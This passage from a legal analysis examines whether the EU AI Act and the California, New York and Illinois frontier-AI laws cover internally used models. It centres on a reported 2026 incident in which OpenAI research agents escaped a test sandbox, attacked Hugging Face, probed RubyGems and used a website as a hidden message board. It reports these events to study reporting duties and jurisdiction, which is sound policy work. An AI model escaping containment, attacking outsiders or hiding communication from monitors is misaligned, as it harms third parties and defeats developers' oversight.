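Placing on the market is harder to apply to internal use. Under Article 3(10), supply "in the course of a commercial activity" counts even when it is free of charge. Pistillo points to the EU's deforestation regulation, which defines commercial activity to include use in a trader's own business, and suggests that the term could have the same meaning in the AI Act. A developer would then place a tool on the market by giving it to its own staff. Pistillo doubts this reading because it strains the ordinary meaning of "market" and leaves almost no difference between the two triggers. The comparison also supports the opposite reading, since EU legislators wrote own use into the definition in the deforestation regulation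 but not into the AI Act.

Article 2(1)(b) covers deployers located in the Union, wherever the system was built. The Act therefore applies to a Dublin office that uses an agent built in California. But deployers have few duties unless they use the system for a purpose the Act classes as high-risk, so this provision does little to regulate internal use.

The remaining route does not require anyone in Europe to have access to the system. Article 2(1)(c) covers foreign providers and deployers when "the output produced by the AI system is used in the Union". Pistillo gives the example of a developer that runs an internal research system abroad and sends its results to staff in the EU, who use them in their work. The limits of this provision are unclear. If it covered code that an internal agent in California wrote and that ended up in an app on European phones, it would apply to almost every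 American software company. Recital 22 limits the provision to output "intended to be used in the Union". The provision would probably not apply after a breach either, because nobody at OpenAI intended its agents' commands to be used on anyone else's servers.

### How Recital 97 turns internal use into market placement

General-purpose models are harder to regulate under the Act because Article 2(1)(a) does not cover putting them into service. On a plain reading, a developer can use such a model internally for years without triggering the duties for models. Article 3(63) also excludes from the definition of a general-purpose model any models "used for research, development or prototyping activities before they are placed on the market".

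Pistillo addresses this by relying on Recital 97, one of the numbered explanatory paragraphs that come before the Act's articles. Under the recital, when a provider builds its own model into its own system and puts that system into service, the model counts as placed on the market. Pistillo argues that a developer makes its model part of a system by connecting it to tools and permissions, and puts that system into service under Article 3(11) by giving it to staff in the EU. The model then counts as placed on the market under Recital 97, so Article 55 applies.

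Pistillo finds this argument more persuasive than stretching the meaning of "market", and it also fits how developers work. A frontier model that cannot run code or read files is of limited use, so most serious internal work involves a system. Another argument is that if internal general-purpose models and the systems built on them fell outside the Act, the Act would cover internal systems built on narrow, weaker models but not those built on the strongest.

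However, the same recital exempts a provider from the duties for models when it uses its own model for "purely internal processes" that are not essential for providing a product or service to third parties, as long as the use does not affect the rights of natural persons. A model that summarises staff meetings would normally qualify, but one that screens job applicants would not, because it affects their rights. A model that writes most of the code for a commercial product, or produces the training data for one, is arguably essential to providing it. This is probably the most important internal use of frontier models, and whether it is exempt depends on how strictly a court reads "essential". A developer could argue that the model is not essential because its programmers worked without it the year before.

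The European Commission, the EU's executive, has published guidelines on the duties for general-purpose models, which list a model "used for internal processes" as an example of market placement. Pistillo takes this as support for the view that the Act covers models that are never released. But the example has to be consistent with Recital 97, so it presumably covers only internal processes that are essential to a product or affect people's rights. The guidelines show how the Commission is likely to enforce the Act, but they do not bind the EU's Court of Justice.

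It is also uncertain how much legal weight a recital carries. Pistillo cites a 1989 judgment in which the Court accepted that a recital may help to interpret a rule, and a series of later cases against using recitals to depart from a rule's text. Pistillo uses the later cases to resist a broad research exemption suggested by another recital. A developer could use the same cases against Recital 97, arguing that supplying a system to its own staff does not count as placing it on the market under Article 3, regardless of what the recital says. The reply would be that the recital only explains what placing on the market means when the provider and user are the same company. That reply is reasonable, but the best case for applying Article 55 to internal models would still depend on a recital, which is not binding on its own.

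### The same model in San Francisco and Dublin

Suppose a company in San Francisco uses more than 10^25 operations to train a model in an American data centre and decides never to release the model. The model runs inside an agent that writes most of the code for the company's commercial products. In January, only staff in San Francisco use the agent. In March, the company also gives it to its engineers in Dublin.

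| Question | January: San Francisco only | March: San Francisco and Dublin |
|---|---|---|
| Has the company put the system into service for its own use in the Union? | No | Yes |
| Is there a deployer located in the Union? | No | Yes, the Dublin office |
| Do people in the Union use the system's output? | Only if the company sends them its results | Yes |
| Has the company placed the model on the Union market? | No | Probably, through Recital 97, if the agent's work is essential to a product |
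| Do the Article 55 duties apply to the model? | Probably not | Probably, on the same condition |

The model is no more dangerous in March than it was in January. Its weights are in the same building, and their theft would harm Europeans just as much. But giving a few engineers in Dublin access may oblige the company to assess the model's risks, report serious incidents and protect the weights in the American data centre. The company can avoid these obligations by withholding access from Dublin, which would inconvenience the engineers there but have few other drawbacks. OpenAI and Anthropic both have offices in Dublin, so they may already have faced this choice.

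In the reverse case, a data centre in Sweden runs the model for users who are all in California. Pistillo notes that it is unclear how courts will interpret "in the Union". But the phrase "own use in the Union" seems to describe where people use the system, so servers in Sweden would probably not be enough for the AI Act to apply. If so, the Act gives the EU little control over a model that an American company trains and runs in the EU only for its staff in the United States.

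### What counts as scientific research

Article 2(6) excludes systems and models that a developer created and put into service "for the sole purpose of scientific research and development". Frontier developers could make a serious argument that this covers much of what they do internally. Under EU data protection law, scientific research is a broad category that includes technological development, applied research and privately funded research. A project need not be small to qualify, either. The discovery of the Higgs boson at the Large Hadron Collider was scientific research, even though about 3,000 people signed the paper announcing it.

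The argument against them relies on the words "specifically" and "sole". A model that also writes code for the company's products has a second purpose. Recital 25 states that any other system used for research "should remain subject" to the Act. It treats "product-oriented" research separately, with a more limited exemption, so the exclusion may not cover research into how to build a better commercial model.

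Pistillo draws on REACH, the EU's chemicals regulation, to distinguish scientific research from product-oriented research. REACH defines scientific research as work under controlled conditions with less than one tonne of a substance a year, while work on scaling up a production process counts as product-oriented. By analogy, a court could look at the scale and purpose of AI research. Pistillo's examples of scientific work include "model organisms", which are models deliberately trained to misbehave so that researchers can study the fault. OpenAI has also trained small models, similar in design to the outdated GPT-2, with most of their weights forced to zero so that researchers could trace how they compute. Improving the use of chips or fixing weaknesses in current products would be product-oriented.

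Pistillo admits that the line between scientific research and commercial development is blurred, because a new learning method discovered in curiosity-driven research may end up in the next commercial model. The analogy with chemicals is weakest on scale. A tonne of a chemical is easy to measure, but a small model can be dangerous and a very large one can serve pure science. Purpose is the better test, although the main evidence of it is the developer's own plans and emails.

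The research model behind most of the July attack on Hugging Face would be a difficult case. OpenAI never meant to release it, which suggests that it was built for research. But customers also want products that are persistent and can work with other agents, as this model was and could. If OpenAI built it to learn how to make better agents for sale, it would be hard to argue that science was its sole purpose.

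### When testing ends

The company has a stronger defence in Article 2(8), which says the Act does not apply to "any research, testing or development activity" concerning a system or model before it is placed on the market or put into service. On the widest reading, this exemption lasts until release, because the developer continues to test and adjust the model until then.

Pistillo reads the exclusion more narrowly, as covering work *on* a model, such as planning, pre-training and post-training, but not work that staff do *with* the model once it is in use. On this reading, the developer puts a system into service when staff start using it for their jobs, and the exclusion ends. Recital 25 supports this, because it preserves the duty to comply once a developer puts the resulting system into service. Article 3(63) is harder to reconcile with Pistillo's reading, because it refers to models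 "used for" research and development. A developer could argue that a model whose only job is to help build the next one is used for development, and so is not a general-purpose model under the Act. Recital 97 again requires that this be the model's "sole purpose", so the argument would at least fail for a model that also does other work.

Even on the broadest reading, the Act does not apply to the training or testing of a model that never goes into service in the EU. If a thief copied the model's weights during training or testing, the developer would not have breached Article 55.

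The exclusion in Article 2(8) does not cover testing "in real world conditions", but this exception probably does not apply to accidental escapes like the summer's. Article 3(57) defines such testing as temporary tests done outside a laboratory to gather data. An agent that escapes its sandbox and attacks a real company has certainly left the simulated environment, but OpenAI did not set out to test its models on Hugging Face.

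### Models that will be released later

If a model is on its way to the European market, however, Article 55 requires the provider to assess risks that may stem from its "development" as well as from its release and use. Companies can show that they comply by signing and following the voluntary General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which OpenAI and Anthropic have both signed. Signatories promise to assess risks "along the entire model lifecycle", including development before release, and to continue developing a model only if they judge the risks acceptable. They must also send a report to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces these rules, describing how they have used the model, including any use in developing or overseeing other models. The Code lists the ability to automate AI research as a source of systemic risk.

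The provider must also notify the Commission within two weeks after the model passes the compute threshold or the provider learns that it will. Because companies plan large training runs in advance, the notice may be due before training ends. This notification requirement is the closest the Act comes to a trigger based on training compute.

The Act excludes development from its scope but can still require risk assessment during development. These provisions are consistent if the duty becomes enforceable at release, when the provider must be able to show that it assessed the risks earlier. Before release, the AI Office may know about a model but has no clear power to order changes to it. If the developer cancels the release, the earlier failings never become a breach. A developer that finds its model too dangerous to sell may therefore have fewer duties under the Act than one whose model is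 safe enough to release, provided that nobody in the EU uses the unsold model.

The Commission's guidelines narrow this loophole. Under them, a model's lifecycle begins with its large pre-training run, and later versions by the same provider count as the same model. If a developer releases one version in Europe and keeps a more dangerous one for itself, both belong to the lifecycle of a model that is on the market. On this view, a developer would have to keep every version from the same pre-training run off the European market to escape Article 55.

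### Was the July breach reportable?

Under Article 55(1)(c), providers must report "relevant information about serious incidents" to the AI Office "without undue delay". In August, Küsters, of the European think tank cep, concluded in *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident* that the breach probably fell outside this duty, because Article 2(8) excludes internal tests of unreleased models and the duty covers only providers of models already on the market. He saw this as a structural gap, because developers carry out the most demanding tests of a model's abilities before they release it. He contrasted this with aviation, where independent accident investigators examine test flights as well as ordinary ones.

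*The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Bastians and Herbosch, 2026) argues that the July breach was reportable, though it agrees that later incidents may not be. One possible legal basis for that distinction is that the attack involved a test version of GPT-5.6 Sol, a model OpenAI already sold, as well as the research model. Article 2(8) excludes only testing done before a model is placed on the market, so it does not cover tests of a model already on the market. If the guidelines are right about lifecycles, reducing a model's safeguards does not turn it into a new, unreleased model.

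If the agents in a future breach all ran on a research model with its own pre-training run and no users in Europe, the damage could be as bad or worse. OpenAI would still have a good argument that it did not have to report the breach to the AI Office. On this view, the July breach was reportable because of which models OpenAI happened to enter in the test. The research model in that test might have shared a pre-training run with GPT-5.6 Sol, which would strengthen the case for reporting, but OpenAI has described the two only as similar in scale.

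OpenAI reported the Hugging Face breach to the AI Office, but this does not settle the legal question, since a company may report out of caution. The Commission encourages such cautious reporting. When it published a template for these reports, it said that filing one is not an admission of wrongdoing, according to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*.

In September a dispute began over an incident that OpenAI had not reported. Independent security researchers revealed that the company's agents had targeted RubyGems, an online registry of software packages, in May and had tried to exploit a recently discovered flaw. OpenAI replied that the agents had used the registry for harmless tasks and to retrieve public information, and that it could not confirm any attempt to exploit flaws. According to Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*, a Commission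 spokesperson confirmed that the AI Office knew of the incident and was in contact with OpenAI but had received no formal report. The company also had not reported a case in which its agents used a German-language website as a makeshift message board. Euractiv suggests that OpenAI interprets "serious incident" rather narrowly.

The Act's reporting duty can be read narrowly. Article 3(49), quoted by DLA Piper (2025), defines a serious incident by its results, which include death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, serious harm to property or the environment, and breaches of EU laws that protect fundamental rights. An agent that tries to break into a software registry and fails produces none of these. If OpenAI's account of RubyGems is accurate, it probably had no duty to report, and it may have had none even if the researchers are right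 that the agents attempted an attack. A near miss can reveal as much about a model as a successful attack, which supports the broader reporting duty that Australia is considering.

The Code of Practice is stricter in that it expressly includes serious cybersecurity breaches, and signatories have five days to make a first report after they learn that their model was involved. In the Hugging Face case, that period would have started on about 20 July, when OpenAI linked the incident to its model. But the deadline depends on when the company becomes aware, and in the RubyGems case the public learned of the incident from outsiders four months later. Küsters recommends that the Commission use the Code, guidance on Article 55 or a separate mechanism to clarify how developers should report incidents from tests before release. The Commission could issue guidance quickly, but guidance cannot create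 a duty where Article 2(8) removes one.

### The AI Office begins to enforce

The duties for general-purpose models have applied since 2 August 2025, and the Commission has been able to enforce them since 2 August 2026. The Commission can demand documents and information, evaluate a model through direct access, and require a provider to reduce risks or withdraw a model from the market. Fines can reach 15 million euros or 3 per cent of annual worldwide turnover, whichever is higher (Faisal 2026, *EU Readies First AI Act Cases Against OpenAI and Anthropic*).

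On 29 August Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, confirmed that the AI Office had sent its first requests for information. The Commission published no full list of recipients, but Huxiu's *欧盟首次对通用人工智能模型发出信息请求函，聚焦系统性风险* (2026), a Chinese legal commentary, reports that they included OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and more than 30 other providers. The requests covered security, external evaluation and how companies monitor the use of their models. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that one question was whether models run in environments they cannot break out of.

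The Commission then turned to OpenAI and Anthropic, whose agents had attacked outsiders. Both companies had volunteered documents about the summer's incidents, but the AI Office found these insufficient and had sent both companies formal requests by October. In November, the Commission further asked how many incidents had happened, where they had affected the EU and what the companies had changed since, according to Uuk (2026) in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*. It also asked about reports that new frontier models are becoming technically harder to monitor.

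These requests partly solve the problem that a regulator needs facts to establish jurisdiction but needs jurisdiction to obtain those facts. OpenAI and Anthropic clearly provide models on the European market, so the AI Office can require information from them about how they manage risk, and their internal incidents are relevant to that. The Commission can also fine a provider for incorrect or misleading answers. It would have neither power over a developer that sold nothing in Europe.

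Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026) quotes a Commission official who told Euronews, "We won't enforce in the testing phase." But under the Commission's legal theory, the Act becomes enforceable if a model escapes the test and affects the EU market, which the official said had happened with Hugging Face. The Commission compares this to a virus escaping from a laboratory. Hugging Face has customers in the EU, and the breach affected some of them.

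Barry Scannell, a partner at the law firm William Fry, told Euronews that the Act clearly does not apply to development and testing, and that its drafters never imagined agents escaping from tests. He called it "a bit of a stretch" to regard an escaped agent as put into service. He seems to be right on the wording, because both triggers require somebody to supply a system or model, and nobody supplies an agent that escapes. The official's theory amounts to a claim of effects jurisdiction, which international law might well allow after a breach that harmed European customers. But a regulator has only the powers its statute gives it, and Article 2 does not mention effects. The closest wording is in the definition of systemic risk, which refers to a "significant impact on the Union market", but that definition describes a kind of risk and does not bring a model within the Act.

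The Commission has a better argument that does not depend on such a theory. Stanciuc (2026), in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*, reports that people familiar with the matter told Bloomberg the incidents could amount to a failure of risk assessment during internal research. Article 55 requires an assessment of risks from development for a model that is on the market or shares its lifecycle with one that is. The Commission could treat the breach as evidence of a poor assessment without having to prove that the escape itself broke the Act. This argument applies well to the test version of GPT-5.6 Sol but less well to the research model. For the Anthropic incidents, it would depend on which model was involved and whether Anthropic had released it in Europe.

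Another difficulty is that the July breach happened a few weeks before the article on fines began to apply on 2 August. The duties already applied, but EU law generally forbids a penalty that did not apply at the time of the conduct, so OpenAI could challenge a fine for the breach itself. The Commission would be safer pursuing failings that continued after 2 August, such as an inadequate risk assessment that the company had still not corrected.

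Bloomberg reported on 4 December that formal investigations of both companies could open that month or slip to January. A Commission spokesperson would confirm only that the Commission had sent requests for information and was assessing the replies. If the Commission opens a case and decides against either company, an appeal to the EU courts could produce the first authoritative ruling on how far the Act covers work before release.

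### Access, remedies and pressure from Washington

When Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview to selected partners in April 2026, the Commission could ask for access to the model but could not require it. The Commission gained the power to compel providers to open models for evaluation in August, almost four months later, and that power covers only models within the Act. If Anthropic supplied Mythos Preview to a partner for use in the EU, it probably placed the model on the market, because the Act has no exception for a small number of customers. If every partner used the model outside the EU, Anthropic could contest a demand for access, and the questions about internal use would arise again for the earlier weeks, when only its own staff had the model.

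The Act's remedies are also less suited to internal models. Ordering a company to withdraw a model from the market has no effect if the model was never released. The Commission can require a provider to reduce a serious risk, and can fine it if it refuses, but cannot send inspectors into a Californian office to check that it has complied. Uuk summarises an open letter in which civil society groups, two members of the European Parliament and researchers including Stuart Russell point out that the most demanding duties depend on what providers declare about themselves. The signatories want the EU to build the capacity to check those claims, including claims about compute and test results.

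A fine against a leading American company would also risk retaliation from the US government. In August 2025 President Donald Trump threatened higher tariffs and restrictions on American chip exports against countries whose digital rules he considered discriminatory. That December his trade representative named European companies, including SAP, Spotify and the AI developer Mistral, as possible targets of retaliation. The threats concerned EU digital regulation in general, and the Commission has continued to question OpenAI and Anthropic despite them. But European developers need American chips, so the threat to restrict exports gives Washington leverage over the industry that the AI Act regulates.

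The EU is also seeking an international agreement on AI. According to a Financial Times report that Uuk summarises, the EU hopes that Trump's losses in the November midterm elections, in which the Democrats won both chambers of Congress, will make an agreement easier to reach. Virkkunen is pursuing one through the G7, the G20 and the United Nations, and has warned that incidents like the Hugging Face breach are often international and likely to recur. Commission President Ursula von der Leyen saw an opening for talks with the new Congress but expected them to take time.

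## California, New York and Illinois: duties on internal use

The European Union can regulate OpenAI and Anthropic only through what they sell or use in Europe. California is in a stronger position because both companies are headquartered in San Francisco. The state's Senate Bill 53 (SB 53), in force since 1 January 2026, was the first American law on frontier AI, and it expressly covers the risks of models that a developer uses only internally. Even so, it did not require OpenAI to tell California that its agents had attacked Hugging Face. New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act and Illinois's Senate Bill 315 (SB 315) follow SB 53 closely and take effect on 1 January 2027.

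New York's governor signed the RAISE Act on 19 December 2025 after negotiating changes to it, and signed the amendment containing those changes on 27 March 2026, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The amendment replaced the whole text, so much of the early commentary on RAISE is out of date. The earlier version allowed fines of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones, as Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* explains. Illinois's bill passed the Senate by 52 votes to 5 and the House by 110 to 0, as LegiScan's *IL SB0315* shows. The state's governor signed it on 6 July 2026, according to Greenberg Traurig's *Illinois Enacts Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, two days before OpenAI's agents began to escape.

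### Which companies and which acts

All three laws define a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 operations, including any later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. A company becomes a "frontier developer" when it starts a training run it intends to take past that threshold, so some duties can apply before a finished model exists. The laws don't cover models trained with fewer operations, even if they are capable.

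Most of the duties on internal use apply only to "large" frontier developers, meaning those that, together with their affiliates, had revenues above $500 million in the previous calendar year. This test can miss developers that never release their models, because a company that sells nothing may have almost no revenue. Safe Superintelligence, a start-up founded in 2024, said it would release no product until it had built superintelligence. Such a company could raise billions from investors, train a model well past the compute threshold and still not count as large.

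Under all three laws, a developer "deploys" a model when it lets a third party use, modify or copy the model, or build it into other software. There is an exception for access given mainly so that the third party can develop or evaluate the model, so a developer can give METR an unreleased model to test without deploying it. Illinois extends the exception to research. None of the laws defines "internal use".

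A large developer must publish a transparency report before or when it deploys a new model, summarising its assessments of catastrophic risk. A model that stays inside the company does not trigger this duty. If Claude Mythos Preview passed the compute threshold, Anthropic's report was due only when partners received the model, six weeks after Anthropic's staff did.

### What a developer must do before release

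The main duty that applies earlier is to write, publish and follow a "frontier AI framework", a document on how the company manages catastrophic risk. SB 53, as reproduced in AGORA's online archive of AI laws (*California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025), lists ten topics the framework must cover. They include the security of unreleased model weights against insiders and outsiders. The company must also explain how it assesses and manages catastrophic risk from internal use, including the risk that a model gets around the company's oversight.

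The framework must also describe how the company reviews its risk assessments and safeguards when it decides to deploy a model "or use it extensively internally". This is as close as the laws come to requiring a check before internal deployment, but the company decides what the check involves and what level of risk requires it to act. A company that breaks its own framework can be fined. For instance, if it promised to suspend internal use of any model that had defeated its monitoring but kept using one, the attorney general could sue. A vaguer promise would be harder to break. New York has tried to discourage vagueness by requiring the framework to describe "in detail" how the company "handles" each topic, while California and Illinois require only a description of how it "approaches" them.

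Large developers must also send the state a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, normally every three months. California lets the developer specify another reasonable schedule, but under the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* and the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, the state must agree to it. The summaries are confidential and exempt from public-records requests. In California they go to the Office of Emergency Services, and in New York to a new office inside the financial regulator.

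Frontier developers of any size must report "critical safety incidents", whether or not they have deployed the model. They indicate on the reporting form whether the incident involved internal use. Only large developers can be fined for failing to report.

| | California (SB 53) | New York (RAISE) | Illinois (SB 315) |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027; frameworks and audits from 2028 |
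| Deadline for reporting a critical safety incident | 15 days after discovery | 72 hours after the developer determines, or has good reason to believe, that one occurred | 72 hours after the developer has good reason to believe that one occurred |
| Deadline if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | 24 hours | 24 hours | 24 hours |
| Registration of large developers | None | Renewed every two years | Renewed every year |
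| Whistleblower protection in the act | For staff responsible for the risk of critical incidents | None | As in California, with a change to the state's general whistleblower law |
| Maximum fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |
| Independent audit | None | None | Every year from 2028 |

The fines are small for these companies. A $1 million fine is less than 0.2 per cent of the annual revenue of any developer large enough to face it, while the EU can fine a provider up to 3 per cent of its annual revenue. Only the state attorney general can sue for these fines.

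### Whistleblowers and auditors

Employees are an important source of information about internal models because outsiders cannot examine them. SB 53 protects employees "responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing" the risk of critical incidents when they report a serious danger to the public or a breach of the law. Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, reports that late amendments narrowed this group and removed protection for contractors. An engineer outside the safety team who saw an agent evade the company's monitoring would have to rely on California's general whistleblower law. That law protects people who report illegal conduct, but dangerous internal use of a model may be legal.

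California's SB 53 already requires the same anonymous internal reporting channel as Illinois's law, with the same monthly updates to the employee and quarterly disclosures to directors, although Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) presents the channel as an improvement on California. Illinois does go further by adding to its general Whistleblower Act, which will protect other employees who report violations in good faith. New York's RAISE Act has no whistleblower provisions, but the state's general labour law protects workers, including many contractors, who report a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety. A contractor may therefore be safer speaking up in New York than in California, despite SB 53's whistleblower provisions.

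From 2028, Illinois will also require large developers to hire an independent auditor every year. The auditor must not have a financial interest in the developer, and its fee must not depend on the result. It can see all the materials it reasonably needs, including unredacted versions of published documents, but the developer may require it to read them on site and take no copies. The developer must publish a summary and a redacted version of the audit report within 30 days of receiving it.

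An independent auditor could discover, for example, that a company had skipped a review its framework required before extensive internal use. No government official would have that opportunity under the California or New York rules unless the attorney general opened an investigation. But the auditor checks compliance with the act and the company's framework, and a company can comply fully with a weak framework. The state also receives only the redacted report, so it can't see all the evidence the auditor saw.

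### What connects a developer to the state

RAISE applies only to frontier models "developed, deployed, or operating in whole or in part in New ...", wherever the company has its headquarters. An unreleased model qualifies if the developer trains it partly in a New York data centre, or if engineers in Manhattan help to build it. It probably also qualifies if staff there merely use it, although a developer could argue that a model operates where its servers are. Because of the words "in part", one researcher who fine-tunes the model from home in Brooklyn might be enough.

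SB 53 has no equivalent clause. It applies to any person who trains a frontier model, but a court would be unlikely to apply it to a laboratory in Seoul with no Californian staff or customers, even though the literal wording would cover one. In *Sullivan v Oracle* (2011), the California Supreme Court applied its presumption that state legislators do not mean to regulate conduct outside California unless they make that clear. Illinois courts apply a similar presumption. SB 315 uses New York's "in whole or in part" wording for registration, but not for its other duties.

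Suppose a San Francisco developer with an office in Manhattan wants to keep a new model outside these laws. Training it in a Texas data centre would not avoid SB 53, because that law applies to the company that trains the model, and its managers would still be making the decisions in San Francisco. Avoiding RAISE would be much easier, because the company could keep the model off servers in New York and forbid its Manhattan staff to work on it or use it. RAISE would still apply to products the company sold in New York, but not to this model. If the company also had engineers in Dublin, it could avoid the EU AI Act in much the same way by withholding the model from them.

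The developer would probably have to move its headquarters and most of its researchers to escape California's jurisdiction over its internal models. If it moved them to Texas and kept selling other models in California, SB 53 would still cover those sales. But a model that only staff in Texas used would have no obvious connection with California, and the presumption against applying state law elsewhere would favour the company. Such a move would be expensive because many of the specialists live around San Francisco and may not want to leave, so for now California's power over internal models depends on the industry's reluctance to move.

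### What the Constitution allows

The US Constitution gives Congress the power to regulate commerce among the states. Courts have inferred from this that states may not discriminate against out-of-state businesses or burden interstate commerce too heavily, even when Congress has passed no law on the subject. Lawyers call this limit the dormant Commerce Clause. In *Pike v Bruce Church* (1970), the Supreme Court held that a state law treating local and out-of-state businesses alike is invalid if its burden on interstate commerce is clearly excessive compared with its local benefits.

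The leading modern case is *National Pork Producers Council v Ross* (2023), which concerned California's ban on selling pork from pigs kept in very small pens, wherever the farm was. Farmers argued that the law in practice regulated farms in other states, which supply nearly all the pork Californians eat. The Supreme Court upheld the law and rejected the idea that such effects almost always make a state law invalid. But it distinguished *Edgar v MITE* (1982), in which Illinois had tried to regulate transactions between people with no connection to the state.

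The pork law applied to something sold in California. A state that regulates a released model can make the same argument, because the developer has chosen to sell there. An internal model has no buyers, so the state needs another connection to it. In California, that connection is the companies' headquarters, and a state may regulate what businesses do on its territory even when their customers are elsewhere. In New York, it is the development or operation of the model in the state. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* suggests that the scope clause could help RAISE survive a challenge on these grounds. But the clause also means that RAISE doesn't cover a model kept entirely out of New York.

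a16z's *The Commerce Clause in the Age of AI* argues that some state AI bills would impose significant costs on developers elsewhere, often with unclear benefits at home. a16z is a venture capital firm that invests in AI companies, so it has an interest in the outcome. Its argument would carry more weight against a law that dictated how to build a model, because a developer cannot easily train a separate version for each state. These three laws mostly require documents and reports, and because their definitions are nearly identical, one framework could largely satisfy all of them. The benefit is preventing a catastrophe that could hit the state's own residents. On the *Pike* test, I would expect the laws to survive where the developer or the work is in the state, and to be most vulnerable if California or Illinois applied its duties to a model built and used entirely elsewhere.

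### The July 2026 breach as a test

Only SB 53 was in force when OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face. If the models passed the compute threshold and the attack was a "critical safety incident", OpenAI had to report it within 15 days. The company linked the attack to its models on 20 July, so a report would have been due by 4 August.

A developer must report the theft of a model's weights, or loss of control of a model, only if the incident causes death or bodily injury. OpenAI clearly lost control of its models, but nobody was hurt, so that incident would not count under this rule.

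A developer must also report harm from the "materialization of a catastrophic risk". The statute's description of such a risk closely fits what the agents did, since it includes a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight and a model evading its developer's control. But the risk must be of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. The more natural reading is that harm on this scale must actually occur, though someone might argue that a smaller attack also shows such a risk materialising. The damage at Hugging Face was far below these thresholds.

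Under SB 53, deception can be reportable even if it does no harm. The model must have used deceptive techniques against its developer to subvert controls or monitoring, in a way that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk. The law excludes deception in "an evaluation designed to elicit this behavior". KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* cites this exclusion as a reason OpenAI did not have to report. But the exclusion covers only evaluations designed to elicit deception, and ExploitGym tested whether models could hack. OpenAI's better defence is that exploiting a software flaw to escape is not the same as deceiving the developer. The agents' hidden message board is the best evidence against this defence. Even if a court accepted that the board was deceptive, California would still have to show that it demonstrated materially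 increased catastrophic risk.

New York's and Illinois's laws would not have required a report either, even if they had been in force. They define critical safety incidents in the same words as California's does, so their shorter deadlines would have made no difference. The version of RAISE that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 also covered a model acting on its own in ways no user had requested, if the incident gave demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm. The attack on Hugging Face might well have met that test, but the March 2026 amendment removed that provision. Late amendments to California's SB 53 also limited some categories to incidents that actually cause harm.

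SB 53's other duties may still have applied. If OpenAI reassessed the risks of internal use after the breach, it had to send California a summary. If its handling of the June and July warnings broke a commitment in its own framework, the attorney general could seek a fine. The duty to review a model before using it "extensively" is less certain to have applied, because only a few employees used the research model behind most of the attack, though they ran it as a large group of agents.

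A wider definition might not have helped Australia after the Medicare breach. California may pass incident reports to the federal government and its own state agencies, but SB 53 does not mention foreign governments. New York may share reports with "other governmental entities", a phrase broad enough to include foreign governments, but it is not required to share them.

### The case for a light law

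Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote SB 53, told KQED after the breach that he still considered the law strong. There are good reasons for its narrow scope. Safety researchers deliberately provoke models into deceiving them, and if every success counted as an incident, companies would have a reason to run fewer such tests. The exception for outside evaluators lets a developer have a model examined early without publishing a transparency report. A small emergency office might also struggle to find the important cases among thousands of minor ones.

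*Trust but Verify* (2026), a report by Scott Singer and colleagues for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a think tank, argues more broadly that regulating too early could entrench rules that do not work, while waiting could leave people exposed to serious harm. Singer and colleagues see SB 53 as a way to collect evidence in the meantime. Companies, which have most of the expertise, design their own safeguards and disclose the evidence behind them, and public bodies check their claims. Since working on the report, some contributors have moved to Anthropic, OpenAI and the Californian office that receives companies' reports under SB 53.

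The legislature also knew that it was mostly giving legal force to existing practice. It acknowledged in SB 53's findings that the major developers had already adopted frameworks voluntarily, and Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law* describes the law in similar terms. But a company can no longer quietly abandon its framework, because it must publish any materially changed version, with its reasons, within 30 days of the change.

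### The missing means of verification

SB 53's "trust but verify" approach is weak on verification. Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group that wants stronger rules, argues in *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) that the law has no systematic way to check compliance and depends on journalists, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions. The text of SB 53 supports this criticism. The Office of Emergency Services receives summaries, but the act gives it no right to inspect a company, test a model or see the data behind a summary.

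In September, the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of failing to publish risk assessments that it had committed to, including one on loss of control, according to *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases* (Forlini, 2026). The group could check a released model by comparing OpenAI's commitments with what the company had published. It could not have done the same for an internal model, because the summaries are confidential and nobody outside would have known which model to ask about.

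The word "extensively", which Kwon and Casper criticised and Illinois has since copied, adds to the problem because it is undefined. A company could measure extensive use by the number of employees using the model, the computing power involved or the model's freedom to act alone. These measures would give different results for a research model that three people use to run thousands of agents. Some flexibility is sensible while working practices are changing so fast, but the legislature could at least have required each company to state its measure in its framework, so that outsiders could see what it counted as extensive use.

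By September, Wiener had called SB 53's failure to cover the breach a mistake, according to *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026). OpenAI, which had opposed SB 53 in 2025, also asked California to strengthen it (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*). In a LinkedIn post, OpenAI proposed requiring developers to monitor frontier models for serious incidents during training and evaluation, and to improve cybersecurity throughout development. Those duties would apply at the stage when the July attack happened. But monitoring would not inform the state unless California also widened the definition of a reportable incident. Singer and colleagues likewise conclude that California needs to ensure it receives enough information about serious incidents.

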